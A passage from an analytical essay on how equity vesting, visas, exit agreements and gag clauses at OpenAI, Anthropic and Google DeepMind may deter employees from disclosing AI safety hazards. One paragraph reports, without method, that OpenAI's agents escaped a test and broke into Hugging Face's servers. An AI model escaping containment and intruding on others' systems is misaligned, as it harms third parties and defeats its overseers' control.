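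Coxon did not say how large his grant was. If it vested evenly over four years, he would have received one-eighth of it at six months and the rest over the next three and a half years. He left two months too early to receive the first shares, which would have vested in early November, shortly before the listing. Anthropic had announced its draft filing in June, so he had reason to expect that the shares might soon be worth a lot of money.

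His resignation shows that unvested equity does not stop everyone from leaving and criticising their employer. Giving it up may have made his warning more persuasive. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills, who reported that the post had more than 115 million views. He also criticised OpenAI while he still owned part of it, so a warning that hurt both companies would have cost him money.

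One resignation cannot show how often equity keeps people quiet, because those who decide to stay silent do not give interviews. Coxon may also have been unusually able to afford to resign, since he had equity from an earlier job. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably waited until their stock vested, but they could also have taken years to become worried enough to leave.

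The case provides even less evidence about the disclosure of confidential hazards. Coxon gave his opinion of where the industry was heading. He did not reveal any failed test or dangerous capability that Anthropic was hiding, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety.

The response from employees still at Anthropic is stronger evidence against the idea that equity silences staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current employees had replied in agreement.

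Hubinger may not have risked much by saying this. AI companies have themselves warned that the technology could threaten humanity, and he added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. An employee who contradicted the company about the safety of a particular product might get a very different reception.

Anthropic's listing succeeded despite Coxon's warning. Ten weeks after the warning, the company sold its shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Investors may already have known that some researchers feared disaster. News that the company had concealed a serious defect could affect the share price much more, and employees who held stock would have more reason to fear that news.

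### Wealth, mobility and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI researchers are among the richest and most employable workers in the world, so it is hard to see them as dependent on anyone. Many of those who sold OpenAI shares in 2025 could probably have retired. AI workers also speak out. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

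The letter shows that a large group of employees was willing to take a public position on a sensitive question, which would be hard to explain if equity made staff afraid to say anything about safety. But joining a collective appeal about policy is much safer for an employee than revealing a confidential hazard alone.

A company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of employees for signing the same letter. The signatories also did not have to reveal secrets or accuse their employers of wrongdoing. They asked for government action that would also affect competitors, which some employers could accept. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's listing documents to mean that Anthropic would not pace development alone and that most of the necessary measures had to apply across the industry.

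Someone who reveals a hidden hazard has none of these advantages. If six people have seen a test result, the company has only six suspects. A non-disclosure agreement may cover the evidence, and the accusation is against one company rather than the whole industry.

The invented researcher described earlier faced a 30 per cent chance of dismissal and an expected loss of $995,000 for warning the public about a model while still employed. If signing a letter with 1,100 others carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal, with no legal costs and no risk to vested equity, the expected loss would be $2,150. The researcher could sensibly sign the letter and still be afraid to disclose the test result.

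Acting as a group can also protect people who report specific hazards. Durham miners complained about danger through their union branch, so no one man had to take the blame. Staff at an AI developer could do something similar if enough of them knew about a hazard, but secrecy within the company can make this difficult.

The wealth of some researchers is a more serious objection than the letter. A researcher who has already sold $30 million of stock can lose $2 million without living any differently. Fear of losing equity probably does little to deter such people from speaking out, and loyalty, belief in the company's mission or fear of legal trouble may better explain their silence. But the largest fortunes belong mainly to early employees. A recent recruit may have only a salary and a large unvested grant, and may be just as likely to discover a hazard.

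How easily an employee can change jobs also depends on what they have said. A rival developer has little reason to reject someone who signed a popular letter, but it might hesitate to hire someone who published another company's confidential test results, because it has its own confidential information to protect.

Anthropic's listing offers a way to test how much equity affects employees' willingness to speak. If they stay quiet because they cannot sell their shares, they should speak up more as the lock-up ends during 2027. A rise in disclosures could have other causes, such as more dangerous models or a larger staff. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would help separate these explanations as long as OpenAI remains private.

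### Visas and tied housing

For employees from abroad, losing a job can also mean losing the right to live in the country. This is the nearest modern parallel to tied housing. The H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, requires sponsorship by an employer. A worker who loses the job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. A spouse and children who came on the worker's visa may have to leave too.

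The 60 days are longer than the ten that the Jeddo miners had to leave their houses, but moving a family to another country is much harder than moving it to the next valley. Savings may not solve the problem, because a rich researcher can rent another home but still needs permission to live in the United States.

In the model, a visa adds to H, the cost of losing something tied to the job. If having to leave the country would be as bad for the hypothetical researcher as losing $1 million, the expected cost of speaking while employed would rise from $995,000 to $1.295 million, and the exit cost would rise by the full $1 million, to $3.15 million. The visa, like a company house, gives the employer no hold over someone who has left and secured another right to stay.

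Permanent residence ends this dependence, but some applicants, especially those born in India, wait many years for it. Applicants can often keep their place in the queue when they change jobs, although the new employer may have to repeat much of the paperwork.

Little evidence shows how vesting and control over share sales affect staff at AI developers. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training certificates, reports that new hires with uncertain visa status welcomed OpenAI's decision to end the vesting wait, because they would keep some equity if their jobs ended abruptly. This suggests that some worried about dismissal, but not that they had kept quiet about a hazard.

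The parallel with tied housing is also imperfect because the government sets the visa rules, and an employer cannot shorten the 60-day grace period to punish a critic. A well-known researcher may have several companies ready to sponsor a new visa, or may qualify for permanent residence without an employer's help. Less prominent engineers and contractors are likely to depend more on their employer, and they also have less equity and fewer offers.

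## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2019 to 2024

Under OpenAI's terms from 2019 until May 2024, former employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Such a clawback gives a company leverage over people who have already left, which unvested equity does not.

The terms became public after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned." On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) attributed former staff's silence to an exit agreement that bound them for life. Vox published the main documents five days later.

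### The general release

OpenAI's staff held their equity in units, which were claims on the company's future profits. In a separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units.

In a general release, each side normally gives up legal claims against the other. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* explains that even employees who had read their contracts closely could have expected to sign only such a release. OpenAI instead gave them a long contract that included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to recruit its staff and a ban on disclosing the release itself. Because of that ban, current employees could not easily learn from former colleagues what they would have to sign.

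A company that offers severance pay gives departing employees something extra for their signature. OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign their exit papers. One former employee asked for another week and was told that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". The deadline left little time to find a lawyer, and most people signed. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

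Selling the units would have ended the risk of a clawback, but OpenAI could still have sued a former employee for damages. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a clause that made anyone who broke the release liable "for all damages OpenAI might incur". If a former employee's article cost OpenAI a $10 million contract, the company could in principle have sued the writer for the whole amount. One person who had signed wrote in reply that, according to later legal advice, the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But a former employee could have spent a lot on lawyers before a court confirmed that.

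### Exclusion from share sales

One departing employee refused to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers with a different threat. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged.

Barring former employees from tender offers can cost them almost as much as cancelling their units. Suppose a former employee has units worth $3 million and the company bars them from every tender offer. They have to wait for a stock exchange listing, and may get nothing if the company never lists. If there is an even chance that the company lists while the units are still worth $3 million, and the units otherwise become worthless, the exclusion has halved their expected value to $1.5 million.

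Former employees had few ways around such a ban. One who replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had not allowed them to donate their units to charity or give them to a colleague. A company store in nineteenth-century Ohio refused to take a miner's check from a farmer but would take it from the miner, whereas OpenAI could have stopped even the original holder from cashing in their units.

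The harm would also have depended on how long the holder could wait. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024), OpenAI's valuation doubled to $157 billion in the year before its December 2024 tender offer. A rich holder whom OpenAI had shut out of a sale in early 2024 might have ended up better off, but someone who needed the money for rent or a lawyer would have been in a much worse position.

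### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the release.

simeon_c, in *simeon_c's Shortform*, asked him on LessWrong how much he had given up, and whether organisations that fund AI safety work could repay some of it. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He added that his family was doing fine. If his figure for net worth included the equity, the units were worth more than five times everything else the family owned.

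Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. His refusal preserved his right to give opinions and discuss public information, but he still could not publish the results of OpenAI's internal tests, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined.

His case shows that the threat did not work on everyone, but also how much a person had to be willing to lose. In the model set out earlier, a former employee speaks only if conscience outweighs the expected cost. Most people would probably not risk 85 per cent of their family's wealth to keep a right to speak that they might never use.

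Repaying people who refused to sign would have lowered that cost, but simeon_c thought that repaying Kokotajlo in full might be too much for funders. Another commenter suggested paying for a lawsuit instead. A successful lawsuit could have protected every former employee, including those who did not know about the repayment offer.

Kokotajlo may not have lost the units. simeon_c later credited Piper's reporting with making OpenAI give them back, while OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had treated his units as forfeited but had not formally cancelled them. When he refused, he could not have known whether he would keep them.

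### What the executives had signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign. He added that the term should never have been in the documents and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the term dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

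Vox compared these statements with the signatures on the documents.

| Document | Terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Former employees must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
| General release | Non-disparagement and secrecy, in return for units already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the company that held the equity, 10 April 2023 | Vested units lapse without a release; the company may reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and decide who can sell in tender offers | Sam Altman |

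Altman formally approved the clawback 13 months before he apologised for it. The signatures do not prove that he knew about it, because a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading every clause. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon replied with an apology that did not answer the question.

Kwon's position was harder to explain, because the separation letter he signed plainly stated the 60-day condition. He may have signed it as a standard form, but OpenAI's staff were enforcing the condition by email that spring, so at least some people at the company understood how it worked.

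The power to cancel a dismissed employee's units also affected current employees. If the hypothetical researcher described earlier worked under such a clause, and the company used it in half of all dismissals, a 30 per cent chance of dismissal would mean a 15 per cent chance of losing the $3 million of vested equity, instead of 10 per cent. The expected cost of speaking while employed would rise from $995,000 to $1.145 million. However, the clause could only deter employees who knew about it, and few may have read the holding company's documents.

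### Why an unused threat can work

Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity, the clause may have kept former employees quiet. A company has no reason to carry out such a threat if almost everyone signs and then says nothing. One would expect no cancellations whether everyone ignored the clause or everyone obeyed it, so a lack of cancellations doesn't show that the clause was harmless.

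People decide whether to speak based on what they think might happen. The hypothetical researcher, who saw a 10 per cent chance of losing $3 million of vested equity, would be just as reluctant to speak if the company had privately decided never to cancel any equity. OpenAI's emails gave departing employees good reason to take the risk seriously. Altman's assurance could have changed their minds, but he gave it only after the terms became public.

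The former employee who had tried to donate their units wrote that, as far as they could recall, worry about financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They now worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They had signed the release, but it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could cancel their units or stop them from selling. They had also assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They had sold all their units the year before.

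This person nevertheless felt unable to criticise AI developers openly, and believed that many other researchers felt the same. They attributed this mainly to confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company could make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. Signing the release probably had some effect too, because they wanted AI developers to trust them to keep their word.

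That is direct testimony against the idea that the clawback kept people quiet, but it comes from one person in an unusual job. Evaluators need cooperation and information from AI developers, so they may worry more than other former employees about informal retaliation and about getting a reputation for breaking promises.

Leike also criticised OpenAI before it changed its terms, writing on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had resigned only days earlier and still had most of the 60 days left to sign, so he may not have signed anything. Two members of Congress later quoted his remark in a letter to Altman (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

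### The reversal of 23 May 2024

OpenAI's first response had covered only part of the problem. Altman, the chief executive, promised not to take anyone's vested equity and invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him if they were worried. They therefore had to take their concerns to the head of the company they had promised not to criticise.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

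In a mutual agreement, the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. People who negotiate their own terms may be more likely to have such an agreement, and they could include senior staff who know a lot about the company's decisions. Bloomberg described those released as "a majority" of past employees but did not give a number.

OpenAI later described the change more broadly. A spokesperson told The Washington Post, in *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions in May for "all current and former employees". Warren and Trahan interpreted Kwon's 31 July letter to five senators the same way. But NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that Kwon's promise not to enforce these agreements had specific exceptions. OpenAI may simply have left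 the mutual agreements out of its shorter statements. Anyone who had signed one would have struggled to tell from these statements whether they were free to speak.

The messages to former employees also differed. One person, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 when it was still a nonprofit, had never had equity but had signed a non-disparagement agreement. In its email, OpenAI released them from the non-disparagement clause but not from their promise to keep the agreement secret, so they could not say they were free to criticise the company without revealing that they had once promised not to. They asked OpenAI for permission to talk about the agreement and got it, but thought that others might be staying quiet for the same reason.

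Some other former employees received a message that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". A company can change its intentions, so this gave them less security than a formal release. The former employee at METR pointed out that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. The legal effect of an email from OpenAI alone was therefore unclear.

### Who could sell afterward

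OpenAI did not promise in its May announcement to let critics sell their units. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change.

Goldman reports that earlier tender offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who joined competitors. The spokesperson could still have been right, because a company can pay everyone the same price per unit while letting some people sell fewer units. In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual sales.

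The next large sale gave current employees some advantage over former ones. In December 2024 the Japanese company SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, at $210 a share, from about 400 current and former employees who had received their stock more than two years earlier. Each could sell up to $10 million. If they offered more stock than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first and could still sell the full $10 million, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each.

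Stock worth $2 billion was eligible for sale. If everyone had tried to sell all of it, $400 million would have gone unsold, all of it belonging to former employees. Someone who had left with $10 million of eligible stock could count on selling only $2 million of it.

This preference applied equally to former employees who had criticized OpenAI and those who had not. The penalty for joining a competitor also seems to have ended. Goldman noted that three of Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2021, appeared to qualify for the sale if they still owned shares. But staying at OpenAI still gave people a better chance to sell. The equal treatment announced in June was a policy, which a company can generally change more easily than a contract. Only six months later, former employees had seen how different the terms were.

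### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 it emerged that one or more current or former employees had filed a complaint about the agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyer, Stephen M. Kohn, called the agreements "clear violations" of federal law (*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, 2024). He asked the SEC to investigate the agreements and any misconduct they might have discouraged employees from reporting.

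Warren and Trahan quote four allegations from a letter that accompanied the complaint:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
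- Employees had to give up payments that Congress had created to reward and support whistleblowers.

The rule requiring employees to get the company's consent before going to a regulator could have done the most damage to safety disclosure. An employee who asks for consent loses the protection of a confidential report, because the company learns of the plan before the regulator does. The rule about payments also matters, because a reward is one of the few selfish reasons to speak up.

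These allegations came from people in a dispute with the company, and their lawyer's firm specialised in such cases. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected the right to report to any government agency. In his letter to the senators, Kwon added that staff had been able to report concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line" since March 2024, and that the employee handbook banned retaliation. Warren and Trahan asked which document would apply if the handbook conflicted with an employment or severance agreement, which an employee would need to know before relying on the handbook.

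Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The answer could have shown whether the alleged permission rule had any effect in practice. His staff had asked for the company's employment agreements twice in July and had not received them by the start of August.

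The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on the "existence or nonexistence" of complaints (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024), so the lack of an announcement does not mean that it rejected the complaint.

Altman's honesty later became an issue in court. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) covers his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission to enrich themselves, which is a separate question from whether the exit agreements were lawful.

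### How many signed, and what they kept to themselves

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed. The list was incomplete, which would make the estimate too low, but it also included people who might never have received the agreement or might have refused it. One person on the original list had left before any of his equity vested and had never signed. By the start of June 2024, only five people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

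Finding out what the signers would otherwise have said is even harder. Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product was on sale. Fear of losing equity could explain such a delay, but so could confidentiality agreements. Some employees may also have become seriously worried only when they saw how the company handled a release.

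If the clawback had been suppressing a lot of criticism, former employees should have spoken up more once OpenAI dropped it. Nine current and former employees did sign an open letter in June calling for better whistleblower protection, and the complaint to the SEC became public in July. But by then the agreements themselves had become a scandal, which gave people a new reason to complain, so this is only rough evidence that the clawback had kept them quiet.

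The test also provides little evidence about hidden hazards, because the reversal left ordinary confidentiality duties in place. A former employee who knew about a failed safety evaluation could now call OpenAI reckless without risking vested equity, but could still be sued for publishing the result.

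## Non-disparagement clauses and dismissals without loss of vested equity

A company can discourage criticism without threatening pay that workers have already earned. It can ask for a promise of silence in exchange for severance pay or as a condition of employment. Fear of dismissal may also keep workers quiet when they have made no such promise. The disputes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in autumn 2026 were about these pressures, and neither company is reported to have threatened anyone's vested equity.

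| Source of the pressure | What a worker risks by speaking | What happens after the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clawback | Vested equity | The threat lasts until the worker sells the shares or the company gives up its right to cancel them |
| Promise in a severance agreement | The severance pay, and possibly damages | The promise lasts as long as the agreement provides |
| Promise in an employment contract | Dismissal, and possibly damages | The promise may last for life |
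| Fear of dismissal | Salary and unvested equity | The threat ends, although a bad reputation may follow the worker |

A company can tie equity to a non-disparagement clause. In one of its old exit agreements, OpenAI let departing employees keep their equity only while the agreement, including its non-disparagement clause, remained in effect.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In early July 2024, about six weeks after OpenAI gave up its clawback, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described his company's terms on LessWrong. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. The company had come to see even this limited use as conflicting with its mission, and had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June.

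McCandlish also told people who had already signed that they were free to disclose it, and regretted that some of the agreements had been unclear about this. Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. That left some doubt about other criticism, such as a former employee's complaint that the company treated its contractors badly, which might not count as a safety concern.

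Severance is extra money, so refusing to sign costs much less than it would under a clawback. Suppose a departing researcher has $3 million of vested equity, and the company offers $150,000 in severance for a promise not to criticise it. A researcher who refuses loses the $150,000 but keeps the equity. Under OpenAI's old terms, refusing would have put all $3 million at risk.

But someone who has just lost a job and has little saved may still agree to stay silent for $150,000. Companies also tend to pay severance to people they have asked to leave, and some of them will have argued with their managers about something the public would want to know.

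### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and tried to persuade her colleagues to oppose Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. A senior manager refused to let her raise it at a team meeting. In April 2026, she and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive not to sign an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon, but Google signed it.

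Liguori resigned on 20 October 2026 and publicly criticised Google, although her contract banned her from criticising the company for life. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

The two risks differ in size as well as kind. A former engineer might think there is a 5 per cent chance that Google would sue her, and that defending the case would cost £400,000. Her expected loss would be only £20,000, but if she has £100,000 in savings, she faces a one-in-twenty chance of losing all of it and going deeply into debt.

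Another DeepMind researcher resigned over the company's military work that October, and the two departures prompted British staff to look at their own contracts, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports. They found similar clauses. The Washington Post made the dispute public on 3 November after examining one contract and interviewing two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

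Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many employees had agreed to the clause as a condition of getting the job. Dozens of them discussed it internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. They worried that it could stop them from warning the public about the technology they were building. Some doubted that a court would uphold it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one who said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

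A Google executive told the British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google had also changed its contracts for new employees so that the ban on criticism ended when they left. It had not changed existing contracts and did not disclose how many people they bound. A spokesperson said Google had always encouraged open discussion of safety, and the company pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

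The new contracts still seem to bar employees from criticising Google publicly while they work there. An engineer who wants to warn the public without breaking the contract therefore has to resign first. Resigning would cost the researcher in the earlier example $2.15 million in salary and unvested equity.

The assurance to former staff is also less secure than a change in the contract. Breese reports that Google "will not" enforce the clause, while The A.V. Club reports only that it does not plan to. A later executive could decide to enforce it, perhaps against a much more damaging critic. Employees also asked Google to remove the clause from the old contracts, and by 1 December the company was looking into this, according to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

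Liguori told Steinhorn she had found no other leading AI developer with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. OpenAI's terms before May 2024 were at least as severe, since they lasted for life, like DeepMind's, and also put vested equity at risk. As far as anyone has reported, DeepMind's clause did not. Former employees can sell vested shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, on the stock market without the company's approval, so if they keep quiet, it is probably not for fear of losing equity.

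### How much did the clause silence?

British staff had to check their contracts to find out what they had signed. The clause cannot have kept people quiet if they had forgotten it or never noticed it. Similarly, the secret blacklist in British construction could not deter workers who did not know about it. News coverage may have made DeepMind's clause more of a deterrent for a time, because people learned about it before Google had explained what it would do.

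Liguori knew about the clause and spoke anyway. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is another example of speaking out, although the clause may not have applied in that case. It describes sending DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a proposal for limits on the military use of Google's AI, and leaving when the company signed a contract without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

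Both critics objected mainly to what customers might do with the technology, and neither case involved a secret defect in a model. One of Liguori's claims is closer to a safety disclosure. In Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she said Google's staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that Project Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations. Google has maintained that its work for Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

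DeepMind's researchers also have more bargaining power than most workers. Steinhorn reports that they are hard to replace, that the company worries about losing them, and that it has not laid anyone off in years. About 1,200 people in the London office were preparing to vote on union representation, partly so they could refuse some kinds of work on ethical grounds.

The two organisers who spoke to Steinhorn nevertheless withheld their names. They may have been afraid, but they also said they were inspired by a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no public leaders. A union could help with hazards as well as ethics, as one did for Durham's miners.

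### Why people obey promises that a court might not enforce

An employee with good legal advice can ignore a void clause. The best evidence on whether people do ignore void clauses comes from non-compete agreements, in which workers promise not to join a rival for some time after leaving. Courts in some American states, including California, generally refuse to enforce these agreements, but employers there still ask workers to sign them.

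*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to compare those who had signed non-competes with those who had not. Those who had signed were less likely to change employers, and when they did move they were more likely to avoid competitors. This was true whether or not their state enforced the agreements.

Workers with non-competes looked for jobs and received offers about as often as others did, so a lack of opportunities did not explain the difference. But they often named the agreement as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, and were more likely to do so if they thought their employer was likely to sue.

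The survey cannot fully separate the effect of the agreement from differences between people who sign one and people who do not. For example, someone who expects to stay in a job for years may sign more readily. But such differences would not explain why workers cited an unenforceable agreement as a reason for refusing a job.

In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr found that about 70 per cent of workers with unenforceable non-competes believed that a court would enforce them. Telling some workers what the law in their state was changed what they believed and what they expected to do, but for some of them the agreement remained a reason not to take a new job. They may have felt bound by their word, or worried that an employer could make trouble for them even with a losing case.

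If people respond to non-disparagement clauses in the same way, Google's announcement reassured some former employees and left others cautious. Removing the clause would do more to reassure them. Liguori seems to have formed a similar view of her colleagues' caution from her own experience. She told Ette Media that there was a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries".

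However, a worker who obeys a non-compete gives up higher pay, while someone who stays quiet about a hazard usually gives up nothing and avoids a lot of trouble. An unenforceable promise might therefore deter people from speaking even more than it deters them from changing jobs. But a person who believes that lives are at risk may care much less about a contract than someone considering a modest raise.

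Non-competes can also affect speech by making it harder for workers to leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind made some departing staff stay out of the industry for up to a year, which Google defended as standard practice. In the earlier model, a year without work adds to J, the pay a worker loses between jobs, unless the company keeps paying them.

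Changes in state law give some evidence of how non-disclosure agreements affect what workers say. California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws that stopped employers from using them to hide unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, compared workers' reviews on Glassdoor before and after the laws took effect, using other states to account for nationwide changes. In the three states, reviews became more negative and more of them mentioned harassment. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves.

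The study suggests that broad confidentiality terms had been holding back some truthful complaints. But the reviews were anonymous and described bad workplaces, so it does not show that similar laws would bring out technical warnings about AI. The laws also cover only some subjects. Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026) describes a British government plan to restrict confidentiality terms. The plan would apply to non-disparagement clauses, but it deals with harassment and discrimination, so it would not help a researcher who wanted to criticise how a company tests its models.

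### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a serious accident that July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. Korbak was the company's technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

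OpenAI said that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

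The researchers each described a different explanation from the company:

- Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.
- Korbak wrote that the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Talking to METR, he said, was his job.
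- Wang wrote that the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and had asked the IT department to remove it without success.

Balesni called the reasons pretexts. He believed OpenAI had punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, and feared it would use the case to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI denied this and said it remained committed to outside evaluation. It showed NPR a memo in which one of its research leaders "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to the company's safety leadership.

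Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone else. To tell a genuine breach from a pretext of the kind Macdonald described in the mines, outsiders would need to know whether the company had dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches, and whether other safety researchers had shared similar material and kept their jobs.

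The charge against Wang is also hard to explain by contact with evaluators alone. But she was prominent in another safety debate. The three researchers' letter credits her with coining "pacing", the term that gave July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter its name.

It is not publicly known how much unvested equity the three researchers lost, if any, or whether OpenAI offered them severance pay and, if so, on what terms. Their case is evidence about the risk of dismissal, but it cannot show whether equity made that risk worse.

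The researchers warned that their dismissals had already made former colleagues more afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to people still at OpenAI was that "you could be next, without being told why". Nobody has measured this effect, and people who have just lost their jobs may overestimate it. But it is plausible whatever OpenAI's reasons were, because employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid anything similar to what those colleagues were doing.

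Suppose the researcher in the earlier example had thought that talking to an approved evaluator carried a 1 per cent chance of dismissal. With $2.15 million at stake, the expected cost of talking would have been $21,500. If the events of October raised the researcher's estimate to 10 per cent, the expected cost would rise to $215,000. A sensible person might then answer an evaluator's questions but volunteer nothing. OpenAI could reduce this caution without revealing any secrets by telling its staff in writing what they may share and with whom.

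### The case for confidentiality

AI developers have good reasons, including safety, to keep some information secret. A detailed plan of OpenAI's computer systems could help someone break into them. A description of a new training method could let a rival, possibly a less careful one, copy years of expensive work. Chatbot logs can include users' medical problems or legal disputes, and those users have not agreed to let an employee pass the logs to an outside organisation. Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which a company would want to protect whatever it contained.

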